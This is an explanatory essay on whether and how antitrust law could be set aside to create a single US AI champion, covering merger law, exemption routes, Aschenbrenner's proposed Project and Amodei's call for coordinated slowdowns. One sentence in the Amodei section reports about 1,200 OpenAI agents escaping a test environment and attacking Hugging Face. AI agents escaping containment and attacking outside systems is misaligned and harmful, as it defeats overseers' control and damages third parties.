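# Shielding a chosen AI developer from antitrust law: the case for and against a single national AI champion

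## What does it mean to shield one AI developer?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids cartels, monopolisation and mergers that substantially reduce competition. Shielding an AI developer from it means letting one company do what the law forbids its competitors to do, above all buying those competitors or combining with them. The idea comes up in debates about national security. A government that expects advanced AI to determine which country is strongest may prefer one large, well-supplied and well-guarded developer to several smaller ones bidding for the same chips and researchers. It would then pick a company (the favoured developer), protect it from antitrust suits, and merge the others into it or shut them down.

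Suppose seven American companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The leader has 20% of the compute, the computing power used to train and run such models. Four others have 15% each, and the last two have 10% each. The government wants the leader to merge with one of the 15% companies and one of the 10% companies. The merged company would have 45% of the compute and four smaller rivals. Although all three companies are willing, the merger would probably be illegal.

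### The law the merger would run into

Mergers fall under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids one company to buy or combine with another where the effect may be a substantial loss of competition or a step towards monopoly. As the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) explains, the Supreme Court has since 1963 presumed a merger between competitors illegal if it gives the combined company an undue share of the market and makes the market significantly more concentrated. The two federal agencies that enforce the law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index: they square each company's percentage share and add up the results. A market with a single company scores 10,000. Under the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, the presumption applies when a merger takes the index above 1,800 and raises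 it by more than 100. For the invented case the sums are:

- before the merger, 20² + (4 × 15²) + (2 × 10²) = 1,500
- after the merger, 45² + (3 × 15²) + 10² = 2,800

So the index rises by 1,300, thirteen times the threshold. The guidelines date from the Biden administration but stayed in effect after it ended, as the industry association ACT noted in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). Brown (2026) reports in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that an FTC lawyer said in January that the guidelines help the agency judge AI mergers because the field is so volatile.

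The companies could try to rebut the presumption. They could argue that new developers will enter the market and keep prices down, or that the merger brings savings large enough to outweigh the harm. They could also argue, with some force, that shares of compute are the wrong measure, because developers buy compute and the merger's effects would show up in what they sell.

It would be much harder to argue that the country needs the merger. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts decide antitrust cases on market power and its effects on welfare and innovation, and other social and political goals have little influence. The government's actual reason for wanting the merger is national power. A judge applying the ordinary law has little room to weigh that reason, which is why a shield is discussed at all.

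The companies also could not close the deal quickly and argue about it afterwards. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to mergers above certain sizes to notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait before closing, because a merger is far easier to stop than to unwind. The agencies can still challenge a merger after it has closed. A federal judge in Texas struck down the replacement for the notification form, and *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on a possible new rule. The dispute over the form does not affect the duty to notify, which comes from the statute.

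Until the merger closes, the three companies are still competitors, and section 1 of the Sherman Act governs their agreements with one another. The section covers "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", as an older FTC fact sheet quotes it, but the Supreme Court long ago read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, and the standard example is price fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", considering how much market power the parties have and how the agreement affects competition. If the three developers began to share unpublished results, or promised to hold back a model until the others had caught up, a court could examine the arrangement under these rules.

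Companies now have less official help with such questions. The agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in April 2000 and withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports.

A company acting alone can break Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. Being a monopoly is legal. The offence requires both monopoly power and conduct that shuts out rivals by means other than a better product or sharper business sense. Courts usually infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60% together with high barriers to entry. The merged developer's 45% share falls short, but absorbing one more of the 15% companies would bring it to 60%. An exclusive contract with a chip supplier, or a refusal to sell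 rivals something they could not do without, could then lead to a lawsuit.

### Who can sue, and for what

Two of the four kinds of plaintiff that could act against the merged company are federal agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman and Clayton Acts, and only it can obtain criminal sanctions. The FTC also enforces the Clayton Act, and it reaches Sherman Act violations through its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". According to the FTC's guide to enforcement, the agency's usual process may begin with a consent order, in which the company admits nothing but agrees to stop the practice or change the deal. If they don't reach an agreement, the FTC can bring a case before an administrative law judge, whose decision the company can appeal to the Commission and then to the federal courts. In a merger case, the FTC can also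 ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction to freeze the deal in the meantime. A company that breaks an FTC order risks civil penalties.

State attorneys general can also sue under federal law, on behalf of their residents or of the state as a customer, and under their own states' statutes. The Department of Justice counts 55 jurisdictions below the federal level, including the District of Columbia and the territories, and all have competition laws.

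Private businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust suits. They can seek an injunction and damages, and a plaintiff who wins damages collects three times its losses plus attorneys' fees. According to the FTC, Congress set the award this high to make expensive litigation worthwhile for private plaintiffs. If the merged developer had used its position to overcharge a business customer by $100 million, the customer could recover $300 million plus attorneys' fees.

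Suppose that, in the invented case, the Justice Department and the FTC both decide not to challenge the merger. This non-enforcement leaves the law in place, so one of the four remaining rivals, a large customer or a state attorney general could still sue if they met the courts' rules on standing. An exemption is stronger because it is a rule of law under which nobody can successfully challenge the conduct. A government can create one by several routes, which differ in scope and duration. Even a complete American exemption would not bind other countries, and the FTC counts more than 130 foreign competition agencies.

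### Five arrangements

People who want "a Manhattan Project for AI" or "a national champion" often mean quite different things. This section distinguishes five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who controls it | What happens to the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National champion with living rivals | Private shareholders, as a rule | Its managers, whom the government steers with contracts, money and favourable rules | They stay in business, at a disadvantage |
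| Legally protected monopoly | Private shareholders | Its managers, usually under a regulator | The law keeps them out of the market |
| Single project formed by merger | The shareholders of the merged companies, perhaps with a government stake | One board, with the government as partner or main customer | They join the merger or stop frontier work |
| Nationalisation | The state | Officials, or managers whom officials appoint | Nothing, unless the state takes or closes them too |
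| Cartel of several companies | Each company keeps its own shareholders | Each company's managers, within the terms they have agreed | The rivals are the members; outsiders can still compete |

A national champion needs the least relief from antitrust law. If the government only gave its largest contracts to the leader, which has a 20% share, there would be no merger and section 7 would not apply. Section 2 would still restrict the leader's conduct if it grew large enough. A legally protected monopoly is an older arrangement, familiar from water and electricity supply, in which a statute or licence keeps competitors out and a regulator oversees prices in return.

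The merger in the invented case is only a step towards a single project, because it leaves four rivals. The concentration index reaches 10,000 only once they too have joined or stopped. Nationalisation changes the owner but not necessarily the number of developers, since a state could buy the leader and leave the other six competing with it. In a cartel, the seven companies would keep separate owners, staff and models while agreeing on, say, how fast to proceed. AI developers that ask for permission to coordinate on safety are asking for a narrow version of this, which is much less than protection for one company.

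Ownership is also an imperfect guide to control. A private company whose only important customer is the defence ministry may have little more freedom than a state laboratory, and the best-known proposal for AI makes use of this dependence.

### Where the proposal came from

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the safety of very capable AI at OpenAI, published a book-length essay. One chapter, *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast. He also thinks it the least bad option, and gives several reasons:

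- Private companies cannot protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against a determined foreign intelligence service, and whoever copies the weights has the model.
- Nobody should leave a decisive military technology under the sole command of a chief executive.
- Companies in competition may rush through the most dangerous stage, when it would be wiser to spend part of their lead on safety.
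- Only a government could build an alliance of democracies around the technology and enforce limits on its spread.

He pictures the project as closer to a merger than to nationalisation. The leading laboratories "voluntarily" combine (his quotation marks), perhaps in a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. The combined organisation deals with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and Congress funds and supervises it. Private companies take back civilian uses once the danger has passed. In the table, this is the single project formed by merger, with the government in effective control.

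Aschenbrenner leaves open how the companies would lawfully merge, and he admits to doubts about whether a government project would be competent. The forecast also depends on his timetable. Soon after it was published, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny. Aschenbrenner expected the project to get under way between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun.

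Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an official version of the proposal the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

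The details are more modest than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggests. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Secretary of Defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which marks an order as a top national priority. It referred throughout to companies in the plural, and did not recommend a merger or an antitrust exemption. Despite its name, the proposal is therefore closer to a set of national champions than to a single project.

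Later writers made the idea more centralised and were less keen on it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, trace what they call the "US National Project" to Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In their version, the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They grant that centralisation would make safeguards easier to impose and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high, and they argue for an internationally agreed halt. They list how such a project would bring in the other developers as an open research question. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the most centralised version, in which all AGI development takes place in one project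 under direct government control, and suggests that emergency procurement powers might effectively ban all other developers.

### How many developers there are now

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, cited the existence of "at least five frontier AI labs" in the United States as a reason for antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it a blessing that the labs' models overtake one another every week. His argument relies on there being several developers, which makes it close to the opposite of asking agencies to hold back to create a single champion.

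The total is higher if it includes China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a November report that Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) perform near the frontier. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, so these developers may be less independent than they appear. Even so, a single American project would have foreign competitors.

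Counting Chinese developers could bring the index after the merger below the 1,800 line. Suppose a court measured the market by what American customers use, and four Chinese developers had 10% each. The seven American companies would share the remaining 60%, the merged developer's share would fall from 45% to 27%, and the index would be 1,408. It is hard to say whether the Chinese developers' actual share is near 40%. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is difficult to track.

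## How can a government exempt a company from competition law?

In the United States, only Congress can create an exemption from antitrust law, either directly or by authorising someone else to grant one. A president cannot create one just by announcing it, but has considerable influence over the federal agencies that enforce the law. The easiest way to protect a company is therefore for those agencies to take no action against it.

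### Declining to sue, or settling on easy terms

The Attorney General, who answers to the President, can choose not to challenge a merger. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", which gives written guidance on how the antitrust laws apply to particular proposed conduct (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The letter states the department's intentions at the time, but the department can change its mind. The letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs.

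Informal encouragement from officials gives a company even less protection, as *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) shows. In the mid-1930s the major oil companies in the Midwest bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to stop it pushing prices down. When the government prosecuted them for price fixing, they replied that federal officials had known about the buying and approved of it. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had offered antitrust immunity, but only for arrangements that went through a formal approval process, which the companies had not used. The Supreme Court reinstated their convictions. It held that even if officials had "winked at" the programme, companies could obtain immunity only in the way Congress had specified. Developers that merged at the urging of a White House adviser would have no more protection than the oil companies had.

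States can also sue when the federal government chooses not to enforce the law, and they can seek the breakup of a merger as well as money. In 1988 the FTC let American Stores, a supermarket group, buy the largest chain in California on condition that it sell some of its shops. California thought the condition too weak and sued. The companies argued that only the federal government could ask a court to break up a completed merger. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *California v. American Stores Co.* (1990). Section 16 of the Clayton Act allows states and private plaintiffs to seek injunctions, and the Court held that these can include an order to sell the acquired business. A judge may still refuse such an order, for instance if the plaintiff waited too long to sue.

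States don't always win these cases. In June 2019 a group of them sued to stop T-Mobile from buying its competitor Sprint. The Justice Department settled with the companies in July, and the telecommunications regulator approved the deal that autumn. The states' case still went to trial in federal court in Manhattan, where the judge ruled for the companies.

The Justice Department can also show leniency more formally, by suing and then settling on lenient terms through a consent decree. The merging companies might agree to sell a minor product line or license some software, and the department would end its case. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the department has to publish the proposed settlement, take public comments for 60 days and persuade a federal judge that the terms are in the public interest, which judges usually accept. A decree is safer for the companies than a decision not to sue,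 because a later administration would struggle to reopen a claim that the government had settled in court. States and private plaintiffs are not parties to the decree and can still bring their own cases.

### Smaller damages for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps competitors that want to do research together without merging. According to Felstead, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual losses instead of triple damages, and the companies may be able to recover attorneys' fees. The Act doesn't take away anyone's right to sue, and its limit on damages applies to ventures that have notified the Justice Department and the FTC.

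The act also excludes agreements that restrict output, which is a problem for any plan that requires some developers to stop. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A company may stop competing on its own initiative, but assisting another developer presumably requires that developer's consent. Felstead argues that once the two had agreed on terms, a court might treat the arrangement as an illegal agreement to restrict output. He also doubts that the promise will ever take effect, because the charter gives no measurable test for when it applies.

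### Voluntary agreements for national defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for the government's compulsory powers over industry. Section 708 provides for something different: competitors may cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved, and they then have a defence if someone sues them under antitrust law. The procedure, as the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives it, has four main steps:

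1. The President finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. The President may delegate this, and the steps that follow, to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. The official consults the companies, with the Attorney General's prior approval. The Attorney General and the FTC chair, or their delegates, attend the meetings that develop the agreement, and the official keeps a full transcript.
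3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes the finding.

The defence covers civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust laws. Plaintiffs can still sue, and the company then has to prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct fell within the approved agreement. The President or a designated official must also have actively supervised the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. They can also terminate it at any time, and anything the companies do afterwards is unprotected. Congress added many of these controls in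 1975. According to a document on the bill in the Ford Library, the aim was to ensure that voluntary agreements had "the least possible anti-competitive impact".

The government is using section 708 now. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek agreements with American nuclear companies. On 17 April 2026 the Justice Department made the finding that allowed the plans to go ahead, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The plans create a consortium with three committees. One covers the supply of nuclear material, from mining to enrichment, another covers making, using and recycling fuel, and the third covers workforce, supply chains and finance. A similar arrangement for AI could let developers share chips, security methods or research results.

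Section 708 is also one of the few permanent parts of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which describes a House bill to extend them to 2031.

However, it is a poor basis for a merger. The section does not mention mergers, and it requires the participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or of a segment of it, which is hard to reconcile with protecting one favoured developer. A lawyer could argue that the companies merged to carry out an approved agreement, but few boards would risk relying on that argument. If a court disagreed, or if officials ended the agreement after five years, the owners might face a suit to break up a company that had already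 combined its staff, data centres and models.

### Approval by a regulator

In some industries, Congress has let a regulator approve deals and exempt them from antitrust law. Airlines from different countries that want to set fares and schedules together can apply to the Department of Transportation for immunity. If their alliance would substantially reduce competition, the department can approve it only if the alliance meets a serious transportation need or brings important public benefits, and no reasonably available alternative would reduce competition less. The department may count foreign policy among the benefits. Northwest and KLM received the first such immunity in 1993. The department can withdraw immunity. In September 2025 it ordered Delta and Aeroméxico to end their joint venture, and the airlines challenged the order in court.

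Railways have a stronger exemption, which covers full mergers. In 1996 the Surface Transportation Board allowed Union Pacific to buy Southern Pacific over the Justice Department's objections. By statute, a rail merger that the board has approved is exempt from federal antitrust law and from state law. Opponents can ask a federal appeals court to review the board's decision, but they cannot bring a separate antitrust case against the merger.

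No federal regulator has comparable authority over AI developers. If Congress created one, it might exempt some conduct without saying so, because courts occasionally infer an exemption from other regulation. The leading modern case is *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused a group of investment banks of making buyers of popular new shares pay inflated commissions, or promise to buy more shares later at rising prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims because they were clearly incompatible with securities law. It gave four reasons:

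- The Securities and Exchange Commission had legal authority over the conduct.
- The commission actually used that authority.
- Antitrust courts and the commission might impose conflicting rules.
- The conduct lay at the heart of what securities law regulates.

A statute that only required AI developers to publish safety reports would clearly not exempt a merger under this test. One that created a licensing agency to supervise how developers combined and cooperated would be more likely to do so, but the companies would not know until a court ruled. Congress can also prevent courts from inferring an exemption by stating that the antitrust laws still apply, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

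State governments can also shield companies from federal antitrust law. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has held that this law does not stop a state from replacing competition with regulation. Private companies are protected only if the state has a clear policy of doing so and actively supervises them. Tennessee and Virginia used this doctrine in 2018 to let the two main hospital systems in their border region merge, despite the FTC's opposition. A state with a large AI company could try the same, but an AI developer sells across the country, and one state's policy would not displace other states' antitrust laws.

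### Making the developer part of the government

Antitrust law applies to "persons", a term that includes companies. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of suppressing competition in their production. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Postal Service was part of the federal government and not a separate person, so the antitrust laws did not apply to it. By the same reasoning, a federal laboratory that trained AI models would be outside antitrust law, and nobody could sue it for monopolisation, whatever its share of the country's compute.

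A private company does not get this protection by working for the government or by selling it some shares. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture would still need an exemption, because the developers would keep private shareholders and work for the Defense Department as contractors. Congress can also take the protection away. Two years after the *Flamingo* decision, it made the Postal Service subject to antitrust law for products that compete with those of private companies, such as many of its parcel services.

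### An act of Congress

Congress can also pass a law that exempts a particular merger. It did this in 1966 for the two professional American football leagues. The exemption was a short amendment to a tax bill, and it required the combined league to have more clubs than before. Earlier, the Willis-Graham Act of 1921 allowed telephone companies to merge with a regulator's approval. Congress can exempt conduct as well as mergers. Felstead points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which exchanging information about cyber threats "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

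Courts read exemptions narrowly, so a law that allowed the merger might not cover exclusive contracts the merged company signed later. State antitrust laws would remain in force unless Congress overrode them. Congress could attach conditions or an end date, and a later Congress could repeal the exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a much narrower waiver in September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he wants government help, possibly including antitrust waivers, so that competing developers can coordinate on the pace of development.

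### A merger that the President supports

Suppose that, in the invented market of seven developers, the leader, with 20% of the compute, agrees to merge with one of the companies that have 15%. The concentration index would rise from 1,500 to 2,100, which would make the merger presumptively illegal on the same assumptions as before. Suppose also that the President says the country needs the merger, and that Congress has not acted.

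| Who could challenge it | Where | What would stop the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Federal district court | A decision not to sue, or a consent decree if the companies want more certainty |
| FTC | Its own administrative judge, and a federal court for an injunction | A decision by the commissioners not to act |
| State attorneys general | Federal court under the Clayton Act, or state court under state law | An act of Congress that exempts the merger and overrides state law |
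| Customers and rival developers | Federal court under the Clayton Act, or state court where state law allows it | The same act of Congress |
| Foreign competition authorities | Their own agencies and courts | Nothing in American law |

The states are probably the most serious threat to the deal. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) reports that they often join federal merger cases and have sometimes sued independently in state courts, while private challenges to mergers are relatively rare. Some states will also learn of deals earlier. Colorado and Washington now require companies to send them copies of certain merger filings, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), and other states are considering similar laws.

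In *Cargill v. Monfort of Colorado* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a competitor cannot block a merger merely because the merged company will compete harder. A rival developer in the remaining 15% therefore could not sue on the ground that the merged developer would build a better model and take its customers. It would have a stronger case if it rented computing capacity from one of the merging companies and could show that they were likely to cut off its access to weaken competition. A business customer could make the simpler argument that it would have fewer developers to choose from and would pay more.

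Without Congress, the President could probably keep the two federal agencies out of the case, but a single state could still take the companies to trial. The companies might wait for the result, or close the deal and risk a break-up. Moving both developers into a federal agency would avoid the domestic antitrust suits, but the government would need legal authority and a lot of money.

Foreign authorities can make a merger between two American companies expensive for a company that wants to sell in their markets, though they cannot stop the companies from merging in America. MLex's *SpaceX-Anysphere deal to be reviewed by Australia antitrust regulator* (2026) reports that Australia's competition authority announced a review after SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor. In September 2025, five years after Nvidia completed its purchase of the networking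 company Mellanox, China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law in connection with the deal.

### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers can clear a merger despite competition concerns, a power that American presidents lack. In September 2008 the bank HBOS was close to collapse, and its competitor Lloyds TSB agreed to buy it. The Office of Fair Trading, then the first-stage merger authority, found that the deal threatened competition in current accounts, mortgages and banking for small businesses in Scotland. The deal would normally have gone to a full investigation, but the business secretary, Peter Mandelson, cleared it.

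He relied on the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets a minister weigh listed public interests against competition. The stability of the financial system was not on the list when the banks announced their deal, so the government added it in October. A group of Scottish opponents challenged the clearance before the Competition Appeal Tribunal and lost in December. The whole process took less than three months. A British government that wanted to protect an AI developer could try to add another public interest to the list, with Parliament's approval.

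Even after the merger was cleared, Lloyds had to sell a business with more than 600 branches. Both banks had needed public money, and the state held about 43% of the merged group when it began trading in January 2009. The European Commission, which then policed state aid in Britain, made the sale a condition of approving the aid.

The Commission's merger rules have no equivalent of Mandelson's power. In 2017 Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France agreed to combine their rail businesses. Both governments supported the merger, arguing that Europe needed a champion able to compete with CRRC, the Chinese state-owned train maker. The Commission prohibited it in February 2019. It expected higher prices for signalling systems and very high-speed trains, judged the companies' proposed remedies inadequate, and saw no prospect of Chinese suppliers entering the European market in the foreseeable future.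 France and Germany then proposed letting the member states' ministers override such decisions in some cases, but the EU did not adopt the proposal.

In May 2025 the Commission began revising its merger guidelines, aiming to finish around the end of 2026. It asked how to take account of innovation, resilience, defence and the scale that companies need to compete globally. New guidelines could make it easier for an AI merger to pass by letting the companies present stronger arguments about innovation. But guidelines cannot give politicians a right to approve a merger that fails the legal test. The EU would have to change the merger regulation itself to do that.

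In 2015, the Chinese government had two state-owned train makers that competed with each other for foreign contracts merge to form CRRC. China's Anti-Monopoly Law lets the regulator approve a merger that harms competition if the companies show that it is in the public interest. The law also commits the state to protecting lawful business in state-controlled industries that matter to the economy or national security. When the state owns both companies and wants the merger, the review is unlikely to be much of an obstacle.

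Many Chinese AI developers are private companies, which are less protected from competition law. In 2021 the regulator blocked a plan by the technology company Tencent to merge the country's two largest video-game streaming sites.

### How American agencies have treated recent AI deals

The Trump administration has let some large AI deals through and investigated others. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, two months after announcing the agreement, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. An in-depth merger review usually takes several months (Applied Antitrust, 2026), so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agencies did not conduct one. The case for allowing the deal was reasonable. Cursor gained access to SpaceX's chips, and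 the IPWatchdog commentary *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026) had argued in May that an acquisition would probably increase competition, even though the businesses partly overlapped.

The FTC has also cleared deals without giving reasons. It approved Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the chip maker Intel, as the Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns* reports. In June 2026 it ended the waiting period early for Elon Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, a start-up that makes optical links for AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Secures FTC Clearance to Acquire SpaceX Alumni Startup* (2026).

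Nvidia has had a harder time at the Justice Department. The company announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading open AI models, for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The department has since asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI and use it to harm competitors, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They also said that a wider investigation of Nvidia, begun under President Biden, was continuing. It covers the company's acquisitions and sales practices, including whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half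 of 2027, and the investigation may end without a lawsuit.

Some companies have tried to obtain a rival's people and technology without formally buying the rival. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license chip designs from Groq, a competitor, and to hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, told Nvidia that the arrangement appeared designed to escape antitrust scrutiny. The Justice Department is investigating whether it was, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The fine for failing to notify a merger is at most $54,540 a day, or just under $20 million a year. That is about a thousandth of what Nvidia agreed to pay, so only a court order against the deal itself would deter a company of this size.

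Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council told an antitrust conference in March 2026 that in AI "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", Bloomberg Law reported. His remarks show how the White House then wanted the agencies to approach the industry, but they have no legal force. The Justice Department continued its investigation of Nvidia and later added the questions about Hugging Face. It did so under new leadership, after Gail Slater announced in February that she was leaving as head of its Antitrust Division, less than a year into the job, according to Goodwin. None of these deals combined two of the leading frontier developers, the kind of merger a single project would need.

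## What antitrust waiver have AI developers asked for?

AI developers have asked for antitrust relief that would let them cooperate while remaining separate companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known request in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026. He wanted developers to slow down, but not stop, arguing that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors and that safety research was falling behind. He also cited a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

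### Amodei's two essays

In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has. He also wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on development, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The coordination between developers raises the antitrust problem because they are competitors.

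He said little about the law. Holland & Knight quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote adds that the support could come "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. But the footnote's wording suggests that government mediation might be enough without a waiver. It also doesn't specify who would grant a waiver, which companies it would cover or how long it would last.

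Amodei was more specific about what the developers might agree on. They might require a model that can break into software at a certain success rate to pass agreed safety checks before its developer trains it further or releases it. They might also limit computing power for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. He conceded that companies might find ways around limits on inputs, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

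Even in September a waiver was not his first choice. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulation of all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. His second essay, published on 30 November, develops that idea into five rules for federal legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists:

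- Companies assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers carry out compulsory tests.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The authorities can block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

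With the second essay, Anthropic also changed what it was doing on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) had objected in September that letting evaluators watch the company was not the same as slowing down. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although smaller research runs continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones.

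None of this requires an antitrust waiver. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and a company that delays its own model, or obeys a statute requiring it to wait, has not made an agreement with its competitors. A waiver would matter if Congress failed to pass such a statute, or passed one that left developers to settle the details among themselves.

Amodei does not want the legislation to give companies general immunity either. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He is referring to lawsuits over harm caused by careless conduct, which are separate from antitrust suits.

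### Sharing warnings, agreeing tests and slowing down

How much legal protection developers need depends on what they want to agree about. Suppose one of them finds a way to trick models into helping with a cyberattack and warns the other six. The warning contains nothing about prices or business plans, and customers of all seven companies benefit from it.

The Justice Department and the FTC addressed a similar case in their April 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. They said companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if they used properly designed exchanges to share technical details of threats, such as the signatures that identify an attack, and ways to defend against them. The agencies contrasted these with exchanges about prices, output, costs or strategic plans. The statement built on a business review letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department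 told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a similar exchange. Congress went further in 2015 with the statutory exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

A legal analysis published by Mondaq suggests that the 2014 approach could also cover weaknesses in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. The agencies could issue a new statement without waiting for Congress. Like a business review letter, the statement would not bind other plaintiffs, though courts might find it persuasive.

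Agreeing on safety tests is a little riskier. Developers can usually design a test together if each then decides for itself what to do with the results. But companies can also use a safety standard to keep out a competitor, as the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal to approve the pipes failed by 394 to 390. The Court held that the antitrust laws applied to the steel producers' actions. A test that only the largest AI developers could afford to pass might lead to a similar dispute.

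An agreement to slow down is the hardest to defend because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. If the seven developers all promised not to release a more capable model for six months, customers would go without the better models that competition would have given them. As Holland & Knight explains, courts would apply the rule of reason to such a promise only if it were part of a legitimate collaboration, and would otherwise condemn it outright. Developers would therefore be safer if they jointly funded safety research but each set their own timetable.

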